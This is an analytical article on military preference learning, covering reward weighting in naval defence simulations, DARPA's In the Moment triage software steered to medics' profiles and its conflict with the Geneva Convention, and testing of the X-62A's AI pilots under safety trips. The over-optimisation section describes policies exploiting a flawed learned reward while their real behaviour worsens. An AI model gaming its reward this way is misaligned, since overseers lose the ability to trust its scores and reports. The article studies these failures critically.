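At well-chosen values of the weight $\lambda$, the boats met each standard more often than before: 72% instead of 68% for the circle, 45% instead of 39% for crossing paths, and 60% instead of 52% for taking one attacker each. The defence also held up, succeeding about as often as before with the circle and in 89% to 90% of battles with the other two standards. Some of that improvement may come from the extra training.

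These gains are modest, and raising the weight too far to increase them made the defenders fail. Kim and colleagues report the full range of weights for two of the standards, the circle and the one-attacker rule. Up to a weight of 5, the boats met the standard more often while the success rate stayed fairly steady. At 25 and above, the success rate fell to 0% in both cases, meaning the defenders lost the island every time.

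When a policy maximises a weighted sum of two rewards, a small change in the weight can abruptly change which policy is best. Suppose, with invented figures, that defending the island earns 10 mission points but forces the boats to break the standard half the time, for a learned reward of 0.5. Ignoring the attackers earns no mission points but allows a learned reward of 1. With a weight of 5 on the learned reward, defending is worth 12.5 and ignoring the attackers 5. With a weight of 25, defending is worth 22.5 and ignoring them 25. The best policy changes at a weight of 20, and the behaviour just below that weight shows no sign of the change. The weights 5 and 25 depend on how the researchers scaled the two rewards, so they cannot be used to choose a safe weight for another machine.

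With the circle, the boats continued to meet the standard more often as the weight rose, even after they had stopped defending anything. This makes sense because boats leave their circles to chase attackers. A developer who tracked only how well the boats met the users' standard would have chosen a weight at which every mission failed.

Katz and colleagues avoided this kind of failure in a civilian study at Stanford and Airbus, which used an expert's comparisons to model how air taxis would land. The reward for landing stayed fixed at 10,000, and the expert's answers could only divide a fixed total weight among three penalties, for acceleration, jerk and speed near the ground. The expert could make the landing gentler or faster, but no combination of answers could produce an aircraft that would not land. This method requires engineers to know beforehand which part of the objective is beyond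 dispute.

A commander could also set the balance between objectives directly. A US Air Force solicitation asks for software that turns a commander's intent into a formal utility function for a swarm of 200 drones. *UC-PSRO* (2026) describes one approach, which trains a single policy on many random weightings of the mission's objectives, so the commander can choose new weights during an operation without retraining. Training this way took substantially longer. It also requires people to decide how many points each objective is worth, which preference learning was meant to avoid.

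### Over-optimisation

With the circle, the policy did what the total reward favoured, and the problem was the weight. Over-optimisation is a different failure, in which the reward model itself is wrong. The policy keeps scoring higher on the reward model while its behaviour stops improving or gets worse, as judged by the standards of the people who gave the feedback.

This happens because training searches for high scores, and a score can be high by mistake. If 1,000 policies are equally good and the reward model's errors are random and typically about 1 point, the policy with the highest predicted score will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With only ten policies, it will look about 1.5 points better. A more thorough search therefore tends to inflate the winning policy's predicted score more. The errors also tend to be larger for behaviour that nobody has judged.

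The rule of one attacker per boat may be an example of this. As the weight rose, the boats followed the rule more often at first, and then less often. Kim and colleagues explain that following this rule tends to go together with defending successfully, so the boats followed it less when their defence collapsed. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why this happened as training put more weight on the learned reward, which was supposed to measure how well the boats followed the rule. Either the training had broken down, or the boats had found some other way to earn that reward. Comparing the reward model's scores with the program's verdicts at each weight would show which, but the researchers don't report the reward model's scores.

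The reward model's 94.7% accuracy for this rule doesn't settle the question, because it was measured on battles fought by the original policy, and a policy under heavy optimisation pressure fights different ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing a reward model both on comparisons not used in training and on the behaviour it produces. With the jets, the trees predicted preferences better than the networks but produced worse flying, so both tests are necessary.

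Christiano and colleagues addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons as the policy changed. Bewley and colleagues and Merk and colleagues did the same, but the naval reward models stayed fixed once policy training began. An ensemble can also help, because its networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar behaviour. The quadrotor's exploration bonus rewards such behaviour, which is reasonable in a simulator while an annotator is available to judge the results. Once the judging stops, subtracting the disagreement from the reward would make more sense, to keep the policy to familiar behaviour.

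### Reasons as well as choices

An Army-funded experiment suggests that these worries also apply when the judges are human. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Clemson University with a co-author from the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center. A simulated vehicle had to cross open ground to a goal without hitting obstacles. The training data were 350 human comparisons between routes. For each comparison, the annotator also ticked the reasons for the choice, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness, and the reward model had to predict both the choice and the reasons. In principle, the reasons show why someone preferred a detour, which the choice alone does not.

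Three people then compared routes without knowing which policy had produced them. They chose the routes of the policy trained on preferences alone 33% of the time. When the researchers doubled the weight of the learned reward from 0.1 to 0.2, this fell to 23%. The vehicle reached its goal roughly two times in three, about as often as one trained without human feedback. The drop from 33% to 23% is consistent with over-optimisation of the learned reward, but with only three judges it could also be chance.

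Adding the reasons raised the figures to 65% and 67%. A much simpler change, a penalty on rewards that are very large or that jump from one moment to the next, raised them to 68% and 82% on its own, and adding the reasons to the penalty made no clear difference. Much of the problem seems to have been that 350 comparisons were too few to constrain such a flexible reward model. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty alone is a strong alternative. The reasons may still be worth collecting because they let a person check whether the model predicts that people will praise a route for its clearance or for its length.

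*PATH* (2026), by Chinese researchers including one at the China North Vehicle Research Institute, describes a network that advises people who drive vehicles remotely. It combines the terrain, the vehicle's motion and experts' preferences to recommend where to drive off-road. The network's stated uses are civilian, such as in nuclear facilities and disaster zones. The driver can reject its recommendations.

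### Air combat without pilots' judgments

In air combat, "preference-based" can describe a method that involves no people. *A preference-based Reinforcement Learning method of maneuver decision-making in air combat* (2026), from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, addresses a common problem in training simulated fighters. Rewards for the outcomes that matter, such as winning, come too rarely to learn from, so engineers add frequent small rewards for things like a good position. But a fighter can collect those without winning.

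The Chinese method adjusts the weights of the small rewards automatically. It compares two stretches of simulated combat, treats the one with more of the rare rewards as preferred, and shifts the weights until the small rewards produce the same ranking. The resulting policy won more than half its fights and seldom crashed. The mathematics is close to that of learning from an operator, but the preferences come from the simulator's scores, so a pilot would have no way to mark down a win that seemed reckless.

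Other designers still choose the weights by hand, as the engineers did for the flight trials of the X-62A, a modified F-16. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives a weight of 0.3 to the result of the fight, 0.4 to tactical advantage and 0.3 to avoiding threats, with 1,000 points for a victory and −1,000 for a defeat. Anyone can read those numbers and argue with them. A pilot would probably first point out that the result score has no separate term for losing an aircraft in a fight that the side wins.

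## DARPA's In the Moment: machines matched to a particular medic

When careful operators want different things from a machine, a developer can combine their judgments, as Crowd-PrefRL does, or fit the machine to one chosen person. In the Moment, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, takes the second approach. It focuses mainly on battlefield triage, where a medic decides whom to treat first, so the software's choices can affect who survives even though it carries no weapon.

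DARPA announced the programme in March 2022. Matt Turek, who then managed it, explained in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) that the usual ways of building and testing AI need people to agree on the right answer first. Researchers can check a program that labels photographs against the correct labels, but they have no agreed answer for a program that chooses which of two dying soldiers gets the only surgeon, because good surgeons would disagree. DARPA borrowed an approach from medical imaging. Radiologists each outline an organ slightly differently, so researchers compare the software's outline with the range of outlines drawn by experts and accept it if it falls within that range.

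DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the agency's call for proposals, gives two examples of what the research might eventually produce. In the first, soldiers with little medical training carry software that decides as a carefully chosen group of experts would. In the second, a field hospital runs software tuned to the surgeon in command. Both would work "human-off-the-loop", with nobody approving or supervising individual decisions. DARPA ruled out any approach that needed a person in or on the loop to make difficult decisions.

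DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) names the contractors. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology were to measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the software, and CACI to run the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses took on policy, ethics and law.

The original plan was to spend 24 months on triage in small units, matching software to a group of experts, and then 18 months on mass-casualty events, matching it to one person. The second phase changed and, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, began in April 2025 and extends the method to cyber defence, where the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data can conflict. For example, disconnecting a server to stop a leak keeps the data confidential but makes it unavailable to everyone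 who needs it.

### Measuring the medic

First, a medic works through invented scenarios, choosing between a few options in each. The choices show what that medic tends to prioritize. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents an early set of 62 such scenarios, written by cognitive scientists. In one, an ambulance technician is loading a patient after a shooting when a partner reports a second patient in equally serious condition. The police say that the first patient is an armed robber who shot the second. The ambulance has room for only one patient. A technician who keeps the robber on board scores high on "continuing care", the tendency to stay with a current patient.

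The answers become a profile with one number for each attribute. DARPA wanted a profile to require no more than a few hundred questions. The evaluation team used four attributes. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) defines them roughly as follows.

| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation |
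| Affiliation focus | How far someone ranks patients by how closely they are tied to that person's own military unit |
| Personal safety | How far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | How far someone puts looking for more casualties ahead of treating the current ones |

All four describe what a medic is inclined to do, but they don't measure the medic's skill or whether the inclination is proper.

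### Steering the software to a profile

Kitware's way of steering the software appears in Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*. A language model reads the scenario and all the options. Taking one attribute at a time, it writes a short reason and then scores each option from 0 to 1 for how strongly that option shows the attribute. Five similar examples, already scored, serve as a guide. The language model doesn't make the decision. A formula picks the option $o$ whose scores lie closest to the medic's profile:

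$$o^* = \arg\min_{o} \sqrt{\sum_k \left(s_k(o) - t_k\right)^2}$$

Here $s_k(o)$ is the option's score on attribute $k$ and $t_k$ is the medic's own value for it.

Suppose a vehicle crash has hurt two people. One belongs to the medic's unit and caused the crash, and the other is a stranger who was not at fault. Using invented figures, suppose also that medic A has an affiliation focus of 0.8 and a merit focus of 0.3, while medic B has 0.3 and 0.7.

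| Option | Affiliation score | Merit score | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the unit member first | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Treat the stranger first | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.22 |

The software treats the unit member first when set to A and the stranger first when set to B. The language model's scores are the same in both cases, so switching from one medic to the other requires two new numbers but no retraining.

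In a simpler, earlier approach at Kitware, Hu and colleagues described the attribute in the model's instructions and let the model choose. Adams and colleagues found that models instructed this way had trouble with profiles full of low values, because language models already tend to choose options that look moral and helpful. Leaving the final choice to the formula reduced that bias.

The steering's accuracy depends a good deal on the test. On the 62 triage scenarios, Hu and colleagues' best version picked the intended option 83% of the time when aiming for a high value and 86% when aiming for a low one, but the scenarios' writers had made the intended option obvious to a human reader. Adams and colleagues tested their method on harder material from outside medicine. With a small language model, it chose the option nearest the target 58% of the time on a set of moral questions and 59% on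 a set of chatbot answers, where guessing gets about half right. A model more than twenty times larger reached 68% on the chatbot answers but only 59% on the moral questions. Stronger models have appeared since, but size alone may not be enough. Some of the errors may be due to the labels, which came from three crowd workers per answer.

The evaluators check the copy by giving the medic and the software scenarios to answer and comparing the results. This produces an alignment score, which in DARPA's outline runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). DARPA left the exact formula to the contractors, but wanted the score to predict how much people trust the software. When the target is a group, software scores well if its attributes are close to those of many of the experts, and badly if they are at the edge of the group.

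### How this differs from a reward model

While their profiles are being made, In the Moment's medics answer the dilemmas themselves and do not judge the machine's behavior, whereas operators who train a reward model do judge it. Answering the dilemmas is closer to giving a demonstration, but no policy is trained on the answers.

The objective therefore stays outside the neural network, in a few numbers that anyone can read and change. DARPA wanted this because a commander's intent can change during an operation. It contrasted this with self-driving cars, whose developers set the balance of risks before training, so owners cannot adjust it. Adams and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on many people's judgments has a similar limitation, because its single score reflects what people prefer on average.

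The formula also selects the option that best matches the medic, whereas reinforcement learning maximises a score. For medic A, an option that scores 1.0 on affiliation is a worse fit than one that scores 0.8. Matching removes the pressure towards ever higher scores that causes over-optimisation, but the software will still choose badly if the language model misjudges an option.

However, a profile can include only the attributes researchers thought of, much as Bewley and colleagues' jets could learn only from the features engineers had picked. The four numbers above cannot represent a medic's preference for always treating the youngest patient first. The language model supplies everything the profile leaves out, including what counts as favouring one's own unit in a particular scene.

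### What the medics trusted

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Fifty-two were combat medics, and most of the others were nurses, paramedics, emergency medical technicians or physician assistants. The results cover 64 of the 75 participants.

Each participant first answered the scenarios that measure the attributes. They then saw decisions made by software set to a profile close to their own, by software set to a very different profile, and by a baseline with no profile, and rated how much they trusted each one.

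Trust rose only slightly with alignment. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was .22 when the software matched people on a single attribute (189 ratings) and .23 when it matched them on several (256 ratings). Both results are statistically significant (p = .002 and p < .001), so chance alone would seldom produce a link this strong in a group of this size. The link is likely real, but alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust (the correlation squared). If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the better-aligned decision-maker in a random pair of ratings will be the more trusted one about 57% of the time.

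DARPA had hoped for a higher correlation. Its preliminary targets, which it kept the right to change, were 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second, using a version of the statistic that usually comes out a little lower than the ordinary one.

The other measure looks much better. When asked which of two decision-makers they would delegate to, participants chose the aligned software over the baseline 85% of the time. The preliminary targets were 60% and then 85%, though another passage of the same document gives the second target as 80%.

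Both results can be true. Medics rate trust on their own scales, and some presumably distrust all software while others are easily pleased. In a forced choice, the same medic judges both candidates, so those habits don't affect the comparison, and a candidate with a slight but consistent advantage can be chosen most of the time.

McVay and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 2.75, meaning that each one-unit rise in alignment multiplies the odds of choosing the aligned software by 2.75. This would raise an even chance to 73%, or an 85% chance to 94%. They don't say how large a unit is. If alignment runs from 0 to 1, one unit is the entire scale, and a more realistic improvement of 0.1 would raise an even chance only to about 52.5%.

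DARPA defines the 85% target as the rate at which people prefer aligned software to software that has no information about their attributes. The forced choice also has no "neither" option, so a medic who wouldn't trust either program with a patient still has to pick one. The 85% is therefore not the share of decisions that medics would hand over to a machine, although Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the target as a rise in "the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI" from 60% to 85%.

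Some evidence suggests that the profiles capture real habits. In a virtual-reality exercise where participants moved and acted freely, their attribute scores predicted behaviour such as the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated. McVay and colleagues don't give the size of these effects.

### Whether the trust was deserved

DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the aim as AI that "we're willing to trust" and would not be foolish to trust. The evaluation tests the willingness, which matches the definition of trust that Turek (2024) gives in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, a human's willingness to delegate a difficult decision.

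The participants trusted software that made the decisions they would have made. By this measure, a careless medic should trust software that is careless in the same way, probably more than software that is careful. Testing whether the trust was deserved would require a standard independent of the medic, such as the survival of simulated patients or a review by surgeons who had never seen the medic's answers. Kitware already generates its patients with a physiology simulator, so measuring their survival may be feasible.

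Even in a scenario with no right answer, the software can make plenty of mistakes, such as leaving a patient to bleed while bandaging a sprain. DARPA could reply that the programme deals with decisions that have no right answer to check against, which is true of the hardest cases. But we can still check for those mistakes, and we learn very little about how often the software makes them from knowing that it copies a medic's attributes.

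People can also trust machines that give unreliable advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which participants identified targets in a simulation and then received random advice from a robot. Following the advice lowered their accuracy by about 20%. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by Proto (2022), warned that this tendency to defer to machines can be especially common in emergencies.

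The evaluation measured trust only among the medics who would delegate decisions, but casualties' trust matters too, because they have to live with those decisions. A British team designing a triage drone takes a wider view, at least as described in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*. It considers casualties, commanders and affected civilians as well as the medics who would operate the drone.

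### Affiliation focus and the Geneva Convention

The most serious objection to the programme is that even if the software works perfectly, it will copy the medic's faults, including any that break the law.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily steering can override medical need. In its demonstration, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are worse, so without a profile the software chooses the thief for treatment first. When set to a high value of "moral desert", an attribute much like merit focus, it chooses the other person first because that person has more "moral merit". The paper correctly presents this as the steering working as intended.

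Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which wounded soldiers, including the enemy's, receive treatment. The article also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, among other things.

Medic A, in the earlier example, has an affiliation focus of 0.8. Suppose a soldier from A's unit has a broken wrist and an enemy prisoner is bleeding heavily from the thigh. If treating the soldier first scores 0.9 on affiliation and treating the prisoner first scores 0.1, the distances from A's profile are 0.1 and 0.7, so the software selects treating the soldier first. This breaches Article 12, but the alignment score would be excellent, and A would probably be pleased with the software.

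That calculation didn't include the bleeding, because medical urgency wasn't one of the attributes. Adding it may not help. If A's value for urgency is 0.6, and the two options score 0.1 and 0.9 on it, the distances become 0.51 and 0.76, and the soldier still goes first. The formula lets loyalty outweigh urgency, which the Convention doesn't allow.

Affiliation focus can still be lawful in some cases. If two casualties are equally urgent, there is no medical reason to treat one first. It would then be hard to call it a breach if the medic chose a comrade over a soldier from another unit of the same army. Always choosing a comrade over an equally wounded enemy is more doubtful, given the ban on distinctions by nationality.

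Whether a medic may lawfully favour the unit therefore depends on the circumstances, which a single number doesn't record. A medic who does it only to break ties and a medic who does it half the time, whatever the injuries, could both score 0.5. DARPA anticipated part of this problem, since it asked for software that shows an attribute in the same contexts as the person does. Kitware's newer algorithms also predict how relevant each attribute is to a given scenario. In principle, such software could learn to count A's loyalty only in a tie, provided A actually behaves that way.

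Merit focus conflicts with the same rule whenever the person to blame is a wounded enemy soldier. The other two attributes are less of a problem because they mostly concern where the medic goes and what risks the medic accepts.

The contractors knew that favouring one's own side is a questionable trait. Hu and colleagues' earlier list of attributes included fairness, and they gave favouring members of one's own group as an example of lacking it. "Affiliation focus" is a more neutral name for much the same thing. A researcher could fairly defend measuring it, since some medics do favour their own side and a commander ought to know which ones. Copying it into software is harder to defend, because a biased medic affects only the patients that medic treats, while the software in DARPA's first example would apply its chosen experts' standard across the entire force.

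### The programme's replies

Part of DARPA's answer is to have the software copy people whom the military already trusts with critical decisions. Turek told Proto that which people to copy, and why, was a research question, and that integrity and perceived benevolence affect whom people trust. Careful selection would help, but an excellent surgeon might still put their own side first.

DARPA built ethics and legal work into the programme from the start. The policy team was to advise the other contractors on military policy and rules of engagement, run an ethical review alongside the software's development, and draft a certification model setting out the standards a triage algorithm must meet before anyone approves its use. The stated aim was to go beyond legal compliance and extend the "virtuous intentions" of the experts, designers and users. Crootof (2024), DARPA's first visiting scholar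 on ethical, legal and societal questions, writes in a personal capacity in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* that the agency is also expanding its wider work on such questions from the earliest stage of development. At Kitware, Hu and colleagues logged their design decisions under a published ethics framework, and they acknowledge that malicious users could steer models in the same way.

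These measures are sensible, but they apply to the people around the software, not the software itself. DARPA's plan provides for giving the software military policy and rules of engagement as input, but the selection formula that Adams and colleagues published has no step that rejects an option for breaking a rule.

Turek also expected the research to support both fully automated systems and semi-automated ones in which people can override the algorithm. With an override, people could stop some unlawful choices. Medic A, who agrees with those choices, would be less likely to stop them, and nobody could do so in the human-off-the-loop use that the programme set out to make possible. Gerke asked whether a medic who disagrees with such software would have to follow it anyway.

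The best reply may come from the programme's design, though DARPA has not made much of it. Because the profile is readable, a lawyer can see an affiliation focus of 0.8 before the software is deployed, which would be very hard with a reward model. The developers could then remove every option that violates the order of medical urgency and use the profile to choose among the rest. Medic A's software would treat the bleeding prisoner first but still follow A's habits on when to search for more casualties or how much danger to accept. Katz and colleagues did something similar with their air taxis by fixing the reward for landing so that no expert's answers could change it.

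That repair would lower the alignment score, however, because the corrected software would no longer decide as A does. If the evaluation's findings hold, A would also trust it slightly less and be less inclined to delegate to it. The lawful version would therefore score worse on both of DARPA's main measures, unless the evaluators scored alignment only on the choices that the law leaves open. A also has a personal stake, because DARPA expects that a hospital's commander would likely be held responsible for whatever the autonomous system decides.

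## The X-62A fighter and the problem of testing a learned objective

Nobody can read a neural network the way a lawyer can read an In the Moment profile, so a military has to test one to learn how it will behave. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) did this in a real fighter, the X-62A. Engineers wrote the rewards that ACE's agents learned from, and when pilots disliked how an agent flew, engineers had to turn the complaint into new training. The programme therefore shows how much testing a trained policy needs even when its objective is written down.

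### The 2020 dogfights

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator competition that began ACE. Eight teams built agents to fly an F-16 against a single opponent at close range. In the final, in August 2020, the agent from Heron Systems, which was not a traditional defence contractor, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five of its fights against an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset. The agents had perfect information, including the opponent's exact position and speed. The organisers gave the pilot a display meant to provide the same information, but only the agent could use exact numbers 50 times a second.

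Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed's agent and the simulator's scoring rule. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

This gives 0.4 at 2,000 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 and 1 at 500. The simulator rewarded an agent only for damage, which an untrained agent may never inflict, so Lockheed's engineers added smaller, more frequent rewards based on expert knowledge of air combat, a technique called reward shaping. They trained three policies, each with its own reward for a particular part of the fight, and a fourth policy that switches between them. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping often encourages unintended behaviour. They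 trained their own agents on progressively harder tasks, an approach that can make shaping unnecessary.

The scoring rule gives the highest score at 500 feet, but Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a company account of the later flight tests with real aircraft, puts the minimum separation in the air at 1,000 feet. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agent that beat the pilot in the simulator had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. An engineer can see the scoring rule's conflict with the minimum separation by reading one line of the formula, but with a learned reward model a tester would have to discover it from the agent's behaviour.

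### From the simulator to the sky

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School modified to fly under experimental control software. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, agents flew it 12 times in December 2022. ACE's agents dogfought simulated opponents, while agents from a sister programme fought simulated ones at long range. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that by September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights and had dogfought a real F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the dogfights against the piloted F-16 as the first of their kind in the air.

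*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the official account, reports that the agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent at any time but never had to during the dogfights. The Washington Times noted that neither DARPA nor the Air Force laboratory would disclose who won.

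Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Part of the reason, according to Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, was that the simulator didn't match the real aircraft one to one, so engineers revised the agents between flights. Before flying, the company's agents had already fought millions of simulated dogfights a day and then run on real aircraft hardware on the ground. An agent was also expected to win more than 90% of the fights it started on the offensive and to be destroyed in fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive.

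One of those revisions began when test pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance, which engineers built into training as a constraint. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

This is operator feedback, since the pilots who use the machine were judging it, but their comments affected training only after an engineer had interpreted them. With preference learning, the pilots would have compared clips of gun attacks, and the reward model would have shifted towards gentler approaches without anyone stating a rule. Going through an engineer is slower, and it loses whatever a pilot can't put into words. But it produces a rule that gives a permitted closing speed for any distance, so a tester can count the violations.

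### Safety trips

Engineers could revise the agents so quickly because the X-62A doesn't depend on them for its safety. It has run-time assurance, a separate and simpler system that can override the agents. According to the trade publication The Air Current, the system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 fixed limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the publication that every test flight counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16, although the agents were "completely unproven robots".

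According to the Air Force laboratory, safety trips let its team fly an agent, update it with the flight data, and fly the new version within hours. The published accounts don't give the number of trips. This omission matters because a report that no pilot ever used the safety switch doesn't rule out the automatic system having disconnected an agent.

### Measuring the pilots' trust

DARPA wanted to know whether pilots would trust such an agent enough to attend to other work. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes work under ACE to model a pilot's trust and match it to what the dogfighting software can do. That is a better aim than raising trust, because a pilot who trusts a weak agent is in more danger than one who doesn't.

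Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, made the measurements in flight, with part of their funding from ACE. Pilots flew through real combat manoeuvres and carried out other combat tasks while a simulated agent appeared to be in control. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, how hard they were working, how well they did the tasks and how much they trusted the agent. A system designed to direct the pilots' attention improved their performance, reduced their workload and raised their trust.

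Higher trust is an ambiguous result here. Since the agent was simulated, the experiment couldn't compare the pilots' trust with the reliability of a real one. The In the Moment evaluation had a similar gap, and so does the best-known display of trust in the X-62A. *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, by Hatch and Kozaitis, reports that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft's front seat in May 2024. Kendall may have been trusting the safety trips more than the agent, which would have been reasonable.

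### The flights of 2026

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a US test pilot, listed real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air-to-air combat as things the X-62A's tests still lacked. The first item is out of date, because in April 2026 agents used live data from an infrared sensor pod to intercept airborne targets. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, counts 27 intercepts over eight flights.

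A parallel set of tests used an agent from an outside developer and stronger safety rules. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, explains that these rules stop the aircraft from breaking operational limits that its users set. The original trips only keep the aircraft within a safe flying envelope.

The work has also spread beyond the X-62A. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of several standard F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. The successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use these jets to test agents in long-range fights involving several aircraft. DARPA's programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs in the confusion of war and how far people can trust it.

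### Has a learned reward model flown in a weapon?

The published accounts of these flights don't mention a reward model trained on pilots' judgments, and no public account seems to describe a fielded weapon trained with such a model. The closest case in the earlier sections is Merk and colleagues' small, unarmed quadrotor.

The public record isn't strong evidence that militaries haven't tried learning objectives from operator feedback, because companies have commercial and security reasons to keep such details private. Shield AI, for example, writes that fighter pilots help shape the training objectives but doesn't publish the reward function.

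OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected about two million hours of combat footage by the end of 2024. When people mark the tanks in such footage, a network can learn to find tanks in new footage. This changes what a drone recognises but doesn't teach it an objective. The drone can't learn from the label "tank" whether a particular tank is worth attacking, or whether to wait until the family beside it has left. The same footage could train a reward model if experienced crews rated or compared whole attacks, which would create a different data set with different labels.

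### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy has an unknown probability $p$ of failing in any single run. The chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If some value of $p$ would make a clean record less than 5% likely, testers who see a clean record can reject that value with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate they can't reject is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

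| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If a single run failed, the testers would need more runs to support the bound of 1 in 10,000 in the last row, about 47,000 in total.

The X-62A flew 21 times without a failure, if a failure means that the pilot had to take over. If every flight had used the same software, this record would rule out a failure rate above 13%. But the software changed by thousands of lines per flight. On the strictest reading, each version flew only once, and one flight without a failure only rules out failure rates above 95%. The team didn't need a better figure because the safety trips protected the aircraft, but someone who wanted to remove the trips would need one.

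At ACE's pace of 21 flights in about ten months, 30,000 real flights would take more than a thousand years. Shield AI's simulators could run 30,000 dogfights in less than an hour, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated world. The 2020 simulator had no sensor noise, so no number of runs in it could reveal a failure caused by a noisy sensor.

The runs also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Suppose testers run 30 simulations in each of ten kinds of weather and see no failures. If whether the policy fails depends only on the weather, they have made ten tests, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. The same problem may apply to the 27 intercepts of April 2026. Assuming that no attempt failed, which isn't stated in the accounts, 27 independent successes would give a bound of about 11%. If intercepts on the same flight mostly repeat each other, the eight flights are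 the better count, and the bound is 31%.

Learned objectives also make it harder to decide what counts as a failure. Software can check whether a jet flew below 10,000 feet, the minimum altitude in the ACE tests, but it can't check whether an attack was reckless unless somebody has defined "reckless". A team that could write that definition might not have needed operator feedback. Using the reward model to identify failures would be circular, so people have to watch the runs. At 30 seconds each, 30,000 runs would take 250 hours to watch, and reviewers who miss one failure in ten would weaken the bound on the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 9,000. If they all miss the same kind of failure, the bound doesn't cover that kind.

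### Testing an objective that nobody wrote

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks the specification against the real need. The pilots' rule about closing speed was a specification, so testers could measure whether the agent obeyed it and ask pilots whether it was a good rule. A learned reward model serves partly as a specification, but nobody has stated what it should contain. Testers can show that a policy scores highly on its reward model, but that can mean little. Kim and colleagues' boats followed their users' standard and still lost the island. The reward model therefore needs to be validated, and then the policy does too.

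Testers should first check whether the model predicts judgments it wasn't trained on. They should hold out all the judgments from some missions and, where possible, from some operators. Neighbouring clips from one flight look so alike that a model can do well on a random sample because it was trained on the clip just before.

They also need to know how consistent the operators are. Suppose an operator gives a wrong answer on 10% of comparisons, at random. The operator will give the same answer to a repeated pair 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A perfect reward model would agree with only 90% of this operator's answers. Agreement of 88% is close to that maximum, but would be disappointing for an operator who almost never contradicts an earlier answer.

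A reward model can have high average accuracy and still fail in the cases that matter most. If 5 of 500 comparisons involve civilians near a target, a model that gets all five wrong can still score 99%. Testers have to collect extra comparisons of those cases and report the results separately.

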